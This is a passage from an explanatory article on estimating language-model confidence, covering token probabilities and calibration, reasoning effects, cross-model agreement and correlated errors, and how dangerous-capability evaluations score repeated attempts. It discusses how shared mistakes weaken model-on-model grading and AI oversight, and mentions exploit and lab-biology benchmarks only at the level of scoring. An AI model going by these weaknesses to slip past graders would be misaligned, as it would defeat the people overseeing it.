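The margin shows whether the leading option has one close alternative or several unlikely ones. Some users instead take the difference in log-probabilities, which here is exactly 1, the same as the difference between the two logits. Entropy has the same formula as semantic entropy but is calculated over possible next tokens rather than groups of answers with the same meaning. High entropy means low confidence, and its maximum with four options is ln 4, or about 1.39. For a longer answer, users average the entropy over its tokens.

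When the model writes out its answer, the probability of the whole text y, given the question x, is

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

where T is the number of tokens. Every extra token makes this product smaller, so users often take its T-th root, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The inverse of that mean is the perplexity.

To get P(True), the user makes a second call asking the model whether a proposed answer is true. In the example, "True" gets 0.72 and "False" gets 0.08, with the rest spread over other tokens. To exclude those other tokens, the user divides 0.72 by the combined 0.80, which gives 0.90. This needn't match the 0.68 for option B, because judging one proposed answer is a different task from choosing among four.

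Such signals vary greatly in how well they rank answers. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested seven post-trained models with up to eight billion parameters. The entropy of the answer tokens averaged an AUROC of 0.59 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For OLMo-7B it was 0.50, no better than chance. On trivia questions that came with a source text, it reached 0.86 for Llama-3-8B. Gorbett and Jana point out that entropy is low whenever a model is confident, so it can't flag confident mistakes. They propose having a different model score the answer.

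### Confidence in the wording and in the fact

In the example, the plain probability of "It is Canberra" is 0.40 × 0.95 × 0.68, or 0.26. Most of the shortfall from 1 comes from the first word. The model could have begun with "The" or "Canberra" and given the same city, so 0.26 reflects the number of ways to phrase the answer as well as any doubt about the fact.

Taking the root reduces the penalty for length but introduces a different error. Suppose the model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", with probabilities of 0.90, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99 for the first five words and 0.25 for "Sydney". The length-normalised probability is 0.77, higher than the 0.64 for "It is Canberra". The high probabilities of the first five words offset the low probability of "Sydney", so a user who ranked the two sentences this way would prefer the wrong city.

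The quantity a user wants is the total probability of every text that gives the same answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, write it as

P(Canberra | x) = Σ p(z | x), summed over every text z that means "Canberra"

Nobody can list every text that expresses a given answer, but sampling responses and grouping them by meaning, as is done for semantic entropy, gives an estimate of the answer's total probability. Lettered options avoid the problem with less computation, because a single token represents the whole answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, stress that the model must see the options before choosing. Otherwise, the probability is split between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

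### What post-training does to calibration

Developers train a chatbot in two stages. Pre-training produces a base model, which only predicts the next token of existing text. Post-training uses example conversations and rewards for preferred responses to turn the base model into an assistant. Most of the early evidence for token probabilities as a confidence signal came from base models.

Kadavath and colleagues tested Anthropic's base models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' probabilities matched their accuracy well. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt, but it got much worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, was less reliable. Without examples in the prompt, it was near 50% for typical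 answers. It improved on short-answer tasks when the prompt also showed five of the model's own sampled answers for comparison.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after post-training on part of MMLU. The base model was highly calibrated, and the post-trained version was significantly less so. However, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4 was better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on US medical licensing questions. Answers to which GPT-4 gave a probability of about 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5.

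More recent measurements confirm the damage and show how much it varies. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models on MMLU. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of each version, with the post-trained versions running in their usual chat format. These ECEs cover all four options of each question, not just the chosen one, so they aren't comparable with those quoted for other studies.

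| Model | Option probability, base | Option probability, post-trained | P(True), base | P(True), post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.32 |

Accuracy rose in all six cases while the calibration of both signals worsened. For option probabilities, calibration worsened at least about twice as much in the smaller model of each family as in the larger one. The leading commercial models might therefore be less affected, but their developers rarely publish the calibration results needed to check. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the reports for nine model releases, including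 GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

P(True) also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the models the same answers either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. P(True) averaged 16 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own reply. A user who presents the answer as their own suggestion therefore gets a less inflated figure.

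Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple propose an explanation for why base models are calibrated. Pre-training penalises a model more when it gave less probability to the text that actually came next. If a model put 70% on answers that were right only 60% of the time, it could lower the penalty by moving some probability elsewhere, and training tends to make such easy improvements. Rewarding preferred responses doesn't create this pressure towards calibration. The explanation holds only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how often it would give each answer.

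They tested this in more than 650 experiments, drawing 50 samples per question and grouping them by meaning. Base models that answered directly were nearly all well calibrated, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. Among three models related to Mistral-7B, the one trained on human preferences was significantly miscalibrated, while the one trained only on example conversations was closer to the base model. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *BaseCal* that every post-training stage of another model, Olmo 2, harmed calibration, though they measured average token probabilities rather than the spread of sampled answers.

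*BaseCal* also proposes a fix, which is to run the assistant's answer through its base model and use the probabilities computed there. For Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the ECE from 0.17 to 0.03 on trivia questions, but only from 0.45 to 0.25 on Natural Questions, a harder set. The fix works only when the developer has released both the assistant and its base model.

A user who knows the answers to some questions can instead use them to correct the probabilities directly. Kadavath and colleagues found that recomputing a post-trained model's probabilities at a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed its calibration on three benchmarks. With two options, that turns 99% into 86%. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) fitted a curve from probability to accuracy on mathematics problems, and as few as 50 solved examples brought large improvements. The curves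 didn't transfer reliably to other questions or models. One fitted to Llama-3.1-8B's answers on a hard set raised its ECE by 0.19 on an easier set. Another, fitted to a Qwen model and applied to Llama on the same questions, raised it by 0.46. Like the curve that Zollo and colleagues fitted to agreement rates, these corrections do little to improve the ranking of answers.

### Why the last token misleads after reasoning

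Suppose a reasoning model's chain of reasoning on the Canberra question ends with "so the capital must be Sydney". When the model then writes its answer, "Sydney" is almost the only sensible continuation and might get a probability of 0.99. That number measures how well the answer fits the chain. A different chain might have ended with Canberra, and that answer would have had an equally high probability.

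Ma and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of Qwen3-8B-Thinking's answer-token probabilities on three sets of mathematics problems. The ECE equaled the model's error rate on each set, at 4%, 19% and 3%. The two could match only if the model's confidence was close to 100% on practically every answer, right or wrong.

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) traced the cause in models that answer questions about images. They scored each signal by its prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. The table shows their results for an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems. The self-check is P(True) with "yes" and "no" in place of "true" and "false", and agreement uses ten samples.

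| | Direct answer | Prompted to reason | Version trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64% | 70% | 80% |
| Answer probability | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Self-check | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Agreement rate | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Reasoning made the model more accurate but made the probability of its answer useless as a signal. To find out why, Welch and colleagues took chains of reasoning on a different set of image questions, blanked out every mention of the final answer, and recomputed that answer's probability. The ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 the model achieved without reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21, which indicates that the signal was lost because the reasoning had already revealed the answer.

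The effect varies in strength. On an expert-level benchmark, answer probability still had a ratio of 0.36 for the version trained to reason, compared with 0.45 for direct answers. Reasoning can also weaken agreement as a signal, as it did when the task was to name a pet's breed. There, it made both agreement and answer probability worse signals and didn't improve accuracy.

Using token probabilities from the whole chain avoids relying on the saturated last token, but the results are mixed. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that confidence over the last part of a response tracked accuracy much better than confidence over the first part, while confidence over the answer tokens alone tracked it poorly. Averaging over all tokens, Ma and colleagues got an ECE of 0.01 for Qwen3-8B-Thinking on the standard word problems and 0.14 on the hard set. Given these errors and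 the model's accuracy of 96% on the standard set and 81% on the hard set, its average confidence was probably about 95% on both. The good calibration on the standard set may therefore be largely a coincidence.

In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) examined DeepConf, a popular method that averages confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores each reasoning chain by its lowest average. Mallappa drew 16 chains per problem from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and checked whether the score ranked correct chains above incorrect ones for the same problem. On competition mathematics, the score had an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.72 for preferring shorter chains. Correcting for length lowered the score's AUROC to 0.49. A longer chain has more chances to hit a low point, so the minimum mostly measures length. Mallappa tested only one small model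 and compared chains only within a problem. The score might therefore still help users tell hard problems from easy ones.

### Averaging over chains

The probability that a reasoning model gives answer a to question x is an average over all the chains r it could have written:

p(a | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) p(a | x, r)

The last token's probability is p(a | x, r) for the one chain the user got. Multiplying it by p(r | x), the probability of that chain, doesn't give the average over chains. *PiCSAR* (2025), a method for choosing between chains, scores a chain and its answer together by adding the logarithms of these two factors, log p(r | x) + log p(a | x, r). If a chain has 2,000 tokens with a geometric mean probability of 0.95, the first term is about -103, while an answer at 99% contributes -0.01. The total therefore reflects almost entirely the wording and length of the reasoning, which is the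 same problem as with "It is Canberra", but much larger.

Sampling K chains and averaging the probability of the answer after each one solves this:

p(a | x) ≈ (1/K) Σₖ p(a | x, rₖ)

*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) starts from an answer's average probability across reasoning chains, which can be high because many chains support the answer, even if no single chain is likely. Suppose seven chains out of ten end in Canberra and three in Sydney, each giving 99% probability to its own answer and 1% to the other. The estimate for Canberra is (7 × 0.99 + 3 × 0.01)/10, or 0.696, while counting votes gives 0.7. When every final token is nearly certain, the token probabilities add almost nothing to the count, so a user who sees only the text loses very little.

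Reasoning also weakens the link between how often a model gives an answer and how often that answer is right. A model that must work out a problem can't predict its answer before it starts, so the condition in Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation isn't met. In their tests, base models that reasoned through grade-school word problems were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but often only slightly more common than the others. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on those problems but overconfident on a harder, mostly competition-level set. The same agreement rate can therefore understate accuracy on easy problems and overstate it on hard ones.

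## Agreement and disagreement between models

Repeated samples and token probabilities both come from one model, so neither can reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. A user can put the same question to a second model without special access, and if the answers differ, at least one is wrong. Some participants in human uplift trials could compare several companies' models, and no single company sees such a comparison. How much the user learns depends on how often separately built models make the same mistake, which happens far more often than by chance.

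### Why a second model can catch a repeated mistake

If training taught a model to strongly associate Australia's capital with Sydney, that association affects every sample. A model trained differently may lack it, and will then answer Canberra or make some other mistake.

*FORUM* (2026) shows the effect in visual grounding, the task of finding the object that a phrase describes in an image. When a model answered consistently over repeated samples but the other models disagreed, it was right only 33% of the time. Answers that only one model gave were right 31% of the time, compared with 60% when two models agreed and 85% when three did.

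The same holds for text. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026), Ali found that two models from other families flagged Qwen2.5-7B's errors on MMLU questions with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.65 for 100 of Qwen2.5-7B's own samples. Ali chose that comparison after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test.

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each of 30 competition mathematics problems and tried several ways of choosing among them. The most common answer was right on 11 problems. The answer favoured by a panel of four models from different developers was right on 17, the only problems for which any of the 12 solutions was right. Some of this gain may come from the other models being better at mathematics.

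### The arithmetic of two models

Suppose two models each answer 70% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, both are right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the questions. Both are wrong on 9%, and they pick the same wrong option on a third of those, or 3%. They therefore agree on 52% of the questions, and when they agree, they are right 49/52 = 94% of the time.

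Now suppose each model is still 70% accurate, but both are wrong on 20% of the questions and choose the same wrong option in 71% of those cases.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49% | 60% |
| Only one right | 42% | 20% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 6% | 5.8% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 3% | 14.2% |
| Share of questions with agreement | 52% | 74% |
| Accuracy of agreed answers | 94% | 81% |
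| Accuracy of either model when they disagree | 44% | 39% |

Agreement still improves on the 70% that either model achieves alone, but the error rate among agreed answers has tripled, from 6% to 19%.

The usual measure of this overlap is the error correlation. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for models that always fail on the same questions. For two models with the same error rate e, it is

ρ = (P(both wrong) − e²) / (e(1 − e))

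which in the second column is (0.20 − 0.09)/0.21, or 0.52. It counts only whether both models fail, and says nothing about whether they give the same wrong answer.

A user without an answer key can't tell which column applies, because they see only that the models agree on 74% of questions. Two models with independent errors and 86% accuracy would also agree on 74%, and their agreed answers would be right 99% of the time. An agreement rate of 74% is therefore compatible with an error rate of either 1% or 19% among the agreed answers.

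### Reading one model's answer with another

Comparing final answers ignores how strongly the second model rejects an answer. Gorbett and Jana measure this by giving the second model the question together with the first model's answer, and reading off the probabilities it assigns to that text. Cross-model perplexity (CMP) is

CMP = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p₂(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) )

where x is the question, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the first model's answer, and p₂ is the second model's probability for each token given the text before it. If the answer is the single token "Sydney" and the second model gives it 2%, the CMP is 50. If the answer is "Canberra" and the second model gives it 90%, the CMP is 1.1. A high value is a warning.

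Cross-model entropy (CME) uses the same pass through the second model but measures how undecided it is at each position:

CME = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ p₂(v | x, y₍<t₎) log p₂(v | x, y₍<t₎)

Here v runs over the whole vocabulary. For a one-token answer, CME has the same value whichever city the first model named, because it depends only on the text before the answer. In that case it measures the second model's uncertainty about the question, and can't detect a confident mistake by the first model when the second model is confident in the right answer.

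Gorbett and Jana paired their seven small models, from five families, so that the second model was always at least as accurate as the first. Over 15 pairs on MMLU, CMP had a mean AUROC of 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. CMP's highest AUROC was 0.90, when Qwen-7B checked OLMo-7B, whose own entropy was no better than chance.

The next table gives mean AUROCs for the pairs whose accuracies differed by more than five points. GSM8K is the set of grade-school word problems, and the trivia questions came either with or without a source text.

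| Signal | MMLU | Trivia, with text | Trivia, no text | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model's entropy | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| CMP | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| CME | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Whether the two models' answers match | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

CMP did worse than the first model's entropy on trivia questions with a source text. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B on these questions, CMP scored 0.42, below chance, while Mistral's entropy scored 0.85. The two models were almost equally accurate, and Gorbett and Jana suggest that they had similar gaps in their knowledge. CMP can also penalise a correct answer because the second model would have worded it differently.

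On GSM8K, checking whether the two models' final answers matched beat CMP by a wide margin. This is probably because the second model in CMP reads the first model's working before scoring its answer, so reasoning that leads to a wrong number makes both models assign that number a high probability. A model that solves the problem from scratch isn't influenced by the first model's reasoning.

Matching answers needs only text, whereas CMP and CME need the second model's probabilities for text it didn't write. Matching requires the second model to generate a full answer, but the user gives up little accuracy by ignoring the probabilities. Some of the best matching scores have limited practical value. When Qwen-7B, which got 90% of GSM8K right, checked a Llama model that got 37% right, matching scored 0.99, but a user with both models would just take Qwen's answers. A more useful case is Qwen-7B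 checking OLMo-7B, which got 84% right; there, matching scored 0.92. The study didn't test a weaker model checking a stronger one, or any model above 8 billion parameters.

### Comparing meanings across a panel

Longer answers rarely match word for word. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, score how similar two answers are in meaning and compute three quantities:

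Variation within the model = 1 − average similarity between its own answers

Total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and the panel's

Cross-model disagreement = total uncertainty − variation within the model

Suppose a model answers "Sydney" ten times, so its internal variation is zero. If the panel answers "Canberra" and the similarity between the two names is 0.3, the total uncertainty is 0.7, all of it from cross-model disagreement.

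One study tested five models with seven to nine billion parameters on ten tasks. It kept the total number of samples equal by comparing ten samples from one model with two from each of five. Total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC than internal variation on every task, by up to 0.15. Among the 5% of answers with the least internal variation, cross-model disagreement was clearly higher for wrong answers than for correct ones.

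The method also improved the signal for two commercial models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still a poor signal. The method also works poorly when many different answers are correct. Two good summaries of an article can have little in common, so disagreement between them is weak evidence of an error.

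Users can also combine confidence scores from two companies' models. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) did this for database queries that a model writes from plain-language questions. GPT-4o's score alone had an AUROC of 0.77, and adding Claude's raised it to 0.82. The two scores correlated at only 0.43, so each carried information the other lacked. Even so, a filter meant to hold errors to 30% kept only 27% of the queries, and 24% of those were wrong.

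### How often models share mistakes

The largest survey, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used the published answers of 71 models on the HELM leaderboard and 349 on a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models on HELM were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

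Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, but on HELM the models' accuracy had a larger effect. Being from the same company added about two percentage points to the rate of shared wrong answers, while moving both models from average accuracy to one standard deviation above it added about 13. Choosing the two best models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent.

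Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reach the same conclusion with a different measure. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so Goel and colleagues subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option, computed from their probabilities when these are available. Expected agreement is what that chance would be if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. In the two-model example, CAPA is zero if the errors are independent and (0.742 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.46, if they are shared.

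"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. CAPA, which measures how much models' mistakes overlap, was higher among more accurate models. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Shared mistakes also make it less reliable to ask one model to grade another's answer, because a grader that makes the same mistake will accept it. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but the small model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions. The same grader judged 67% of a large Llama model's answers correct, and the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice versions.

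Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. The 71% in the two-model calculation is the Claude Sonnet 4.6 figure from this comparison.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

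The chance figures account for each model's preference for certain option letters. Six of the 46 questions were missed by all four models. GPT-4.1 agreed with each Claude model on 22 to 29 questions (48% to 63%). It shared ten wrong answers with Haiku and ten with Sonnet, so between about a third and a half of the agreed answers in each of those pairs were wrong.

These samples are tiny. With ten out of 14, the true rate for Sonnet could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 88%. As that rate rises across this range, the 81% in the two-model example would fall from 87% to 77%. The excess for Opus could be due to chance. Ding, who calls the comparison exploratory, drew only ten samples per question from the Claude models and could not control their temperature.

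Newer models show a similar pattern on a different task. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. The three averaged 92% accuracy on 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. To express this as a number of independent judges, Hossain and colleagues use

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

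With a correlation of 0.56 between judges, three judges provide the equivalent of 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent votes. This figure doesn't predict the accuracy of their combined vote, which was 93%. On 300 pairs from a second dataset, where the judges chose the safer response, the combined vote was 68% accurate and the individual judges averaged 71%, so voting slightly reduced accuracy.

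Forecasts look even less independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. But human forecasters face the same surprises, so the higher correlation among models must also come from their making similar predictions.

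### Where shared mistakes come from

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so several models can independently learn a misconception that is common in it. A second model's agreement is then weak evidence that an answer is correct. Some wrong options also tempt anyone who knows a little about the subject. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and attributed this largely to such options.

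Two models may give the same wrong answer because the question draws many models to it, or because those two models are especially similar. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to separate these causes by running 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each question draws models to the same wrong answer, then subtracted the agreement this would produce. The remaining agreement averaged roughly 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

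That correction helps explain shared errors, but users shouldn't apply it when deciding what to trust, because models are most likely to agree unanimously on a wrong answer when all of them are prone to the same mistake.

Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to pick dissimilar models without an answer key. They compressed pairs of models' ordinary writing together, as a zip program would, and measured how much space the shared patterns saved, after correcting for the characters each model uses. The excess of shared errors was 0.17 among the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.09 among the least alike. The link is consistent across benchmarks but weak, and they haven't tested whether choosing models this way improves a vote.

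Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, copies mistakes more directly, and so does building two products on the same base model. Product names may not reveal either practice. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model, text-unicorn, and a model from the company Writer, palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though they knew of no public statement linking the two. A user who consulted both would in effect have had one opinion. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to keep distillation from distorting their results, but that doesn't remove the effect if one developer trains on another's outputs.

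Models can also agree because of biases unrelated to the question. Ali found that Llama-3.2-1B answered "A" in 81% of its replies. Two models that favour the same letter when they guess will agree on questions that neither can answer. Ali rotated the options so that the right answer appeared once at each letter, and counted a question as correct only if the model got all four versions right. A model guessing with a fixed letter preference passes that test at most once in 256 questions.

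Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key make agreement between models look less reliable than it is. If the key is wrong and two models both give the true answer, the evaluator records a shared error. This matters most for accurate models, which make few real errors. Suppose a two-option test has a wrong key on 4% of its questions, and two models are each truly wrong on 4%, independently of each other and of the key's mistakes. The evaluator would measure an accuracy of 92% for each model and an error correlation of 0.46, even though the models' real errors are unrelated.

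Those invented figures are close to what Hossain and colleagues measured for the three leading models. They checked the effect of faulty labels by flipping up to 10% of them at random, and the correlation barely changed. But they ran that check on ten weaker judges with an average accuracy of about 63%, so faulty labels could still account for a large part of the 0.56. A few GPQA questions may also have faulty labels. The true overlap between the strongest models may therefore be smaller than these studies suggest, and experts would need to recheck the questions that all the models appear to miss to settle this.

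### What agreement and disagreement are each worth

If a question has one right answer, two different answers prove that at least one model is wrong, but matching answers don't prove that either is right. This makes disagreement the steadier of the two signals in the two-model example. Either model's accuracy on disputed questions was 44% with independent errors and 39% with shared errors, so a dispute was a good reason for doubt in both cases. However, shared errors reduced the proportion of a given model's mistakes that disagreement flagged from 90% to 53%.

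Disagreement between two models doesn't show which one is wrong, and it is less informative when one model is much weaker. Suppose one model is 95% accurate, the other is 60% accurate, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the stronger model is right about 90% of the time, so a user who discarded all of its disputed answers would mostly discard correct ones.

Adding weaker but more independent models improved a vote only slightly in tests by Hossain and colleagues. The errors of leading models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the vote's accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 scored higher on their own, at 93.3%. On Colombian law, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.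 At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user without an answer key has no dependable way to tell which one.

Demanding agreement from more models raises accuracy, up to a limit. Liu calculates the share of questions on which all M models give the same wrong answer as

Floor = s^M × ∏ ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j), for j from 0 to M − 1, with k = 1/ρ − 1

where a is the models' average accuracy, ρ is their error correlation and s is the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the particular wrong answer that tempts the others. The shared-error example corresponds to a = 0.7, ρ = 0.52 and s = 0.84, and for two models the formula returns the 14% in the table. For four such models it gives about 7%, while all four are right on 51% of the questions. A unanimous answer is then right about 88% of the time, compared with 81% for two models. If the errors were independent, it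 would be right 99.9% of the time.

In Liu's measurements, this limit varied widely by subject. When all four models on the panel agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on 500 mathematics problems, 76.9% on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The last two figures may be unreliable, because the panel's vote scored only 37% on GPQA, while Ding measured 63% for panel member Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 48 GPQA questions. A fault in the prompts or the grading could have produced both the low scores and some of the apparent unanimous errors.

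The mathematics result is more believable because wrong answers to open calculations can differ in many ways, so four models that arrive at the same seven-digit number have probably all calculated it correctly. On a multiple-choice question, four models may all choose option C because they share a misconception, a preference for the letter or a faulty textbook. For multiple-choice questions, a user therefore has to check the agreed answers against known ones. With 50 agreed answers, an observed accuracy of 81% has a margin of error of about 11 points, which is just small enough to distinguish it from 94%.

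## How dangerous-capability evaluations score repeated attempts

Companies that test a model for dangerous capabilities also sample it many times, because any single answer depends partly on chance. There are at least five ways to combine the answers into one score, and for the same ten answers they can give scores from 0% to 92%. Each method fits a different kind of user, so readers can't interpret a score well without knowing which method the developer used.

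### Five scores from ten samples

If a model answers one question ten times and gets it right three times, its average single-attempt accuracy, called pass@1, is 30%. This is how often a user who asks once and accepts the answer would be right.

The probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is pass@k. If an evaluator has n samples and c of them are right, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

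where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong answers. There are 252 ways to choose five samples out of ten, and 21 of them include none of the three right ones, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%.

A more obvious estimate, 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, gives 83% here, but it is too low on average. For example, if a model is right half the time, its true pass@2 is 75%. With two samples per question, the standard formula averages 75% over many questions, while the more obvious one averages 62.5%. On a single question with ten samples, either estimate could be far from the true value.

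The majority vote, scored as consensus@k, depends on how many of the seven wrong answers match. If all seven are the same, the wrong answer wins the ten-sample vote by seven to three. If no wrong answer appears more than twice, the right one wins with three votes. In a vote over five of the ten samples, with ties broken at random, the right answer has an 8% chance of winning if the wrong answers are identical and a 58% chance if they all differ.

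In best-of-k, a grader (a person, another model or an automatic test) picks one of the k answers. A perfect grader makes best-of-k equal to pass@k, and one that picks at random makes it equal to pass@1. Suppose the model is right 30% of the time, and the grader accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in five. A user who takes the first accepted answer out of five gets a right one 64% of the time, while pass@5 is 83%. Raising k further barely helps, because only 68% of accepted answers are right at any k.

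Finally, an evaluator can measure how often all k attempts succeed, which is C(c, k)/C(n, k). This is 3/45, or 7%, for two attempts and zero for five, since only three samples were correct.

| Score | Result for this question | Who gets this result |
|---|---|---|
| Average single attempt | 30% | Someone who asks once |
| pass@5 | 92% | Someone who can recognise a right answer |
| Best-of-5 | 30% to 92% | Someone with an imperfect way of checking |
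| consensus@5 | 8% to 58% | Someone who can only count votes |
| All five right | 0% | Someone who needs every attempt to work |

### When one success is enough

pass@k is realistic when a user can test each answer quickly and the test gives a clear verdict. Exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw, are the standard case. ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), counts a challenge as solved only if the model retrieves a secret string from the target and a judge confirms that it used the intended flaw. A real attacker would also know at once whether an exploit had worked, and wouldn't care which flaw it used.

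For code, pass@k can even underestimate a user's chance of success, because it treats attempts as independent, whereas a real user shows the model its error message and asks for a correction. In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote scripts for a laboratory robot to carry out a routine DNA assembly with a commercial kit. When a script failed to compile, the model consistently fixed the problem in one revision after seeing the error message. All three experiments produced the intended DNA. The model did better than in simulation, where it didn't always check its own work.

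Laboratory advice is harder to test. If the user in the example tries the ten answers one at a time in random order, they need 2.75 tests on average to find a correct one. If each test is a two-week experiment, that takes five or six weeks. A failed experiment also doesn't show whether the advice or the execution was at fault. Suppose the model is right 30% of the time and the user manages to carry out a correct procedure half the time. Five tries then produce at least one success 56% of the time, compared with 83% if the user carried out every correct procedure successfully.

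In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) make a related criticism of the biology tests that companies ran up to mid-2025. Those tests were almost entirely text-based, so they left out physical experimentation, where the sceptics think most attempts would fail.

A user could avoid testing every answer by recognizing the right one, but that takes expertise. Anthropic's September 2026 system card reports that when experts and non-experts worked with Claude Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while the others tended to carry them forward. Participants also found that the model converged on the same design however they prompted it. Both findings suggest that pass@k overstates what a novice would get from open-ended biology advice, because the novice can't pick the best attempt and the attempts differ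 less than the formula assumes.

On multiple-choice tests, pass@k says almost nothing about knowledge. Random guessing among four options has a pass@5 of 76%.

### How developers counted in 2025

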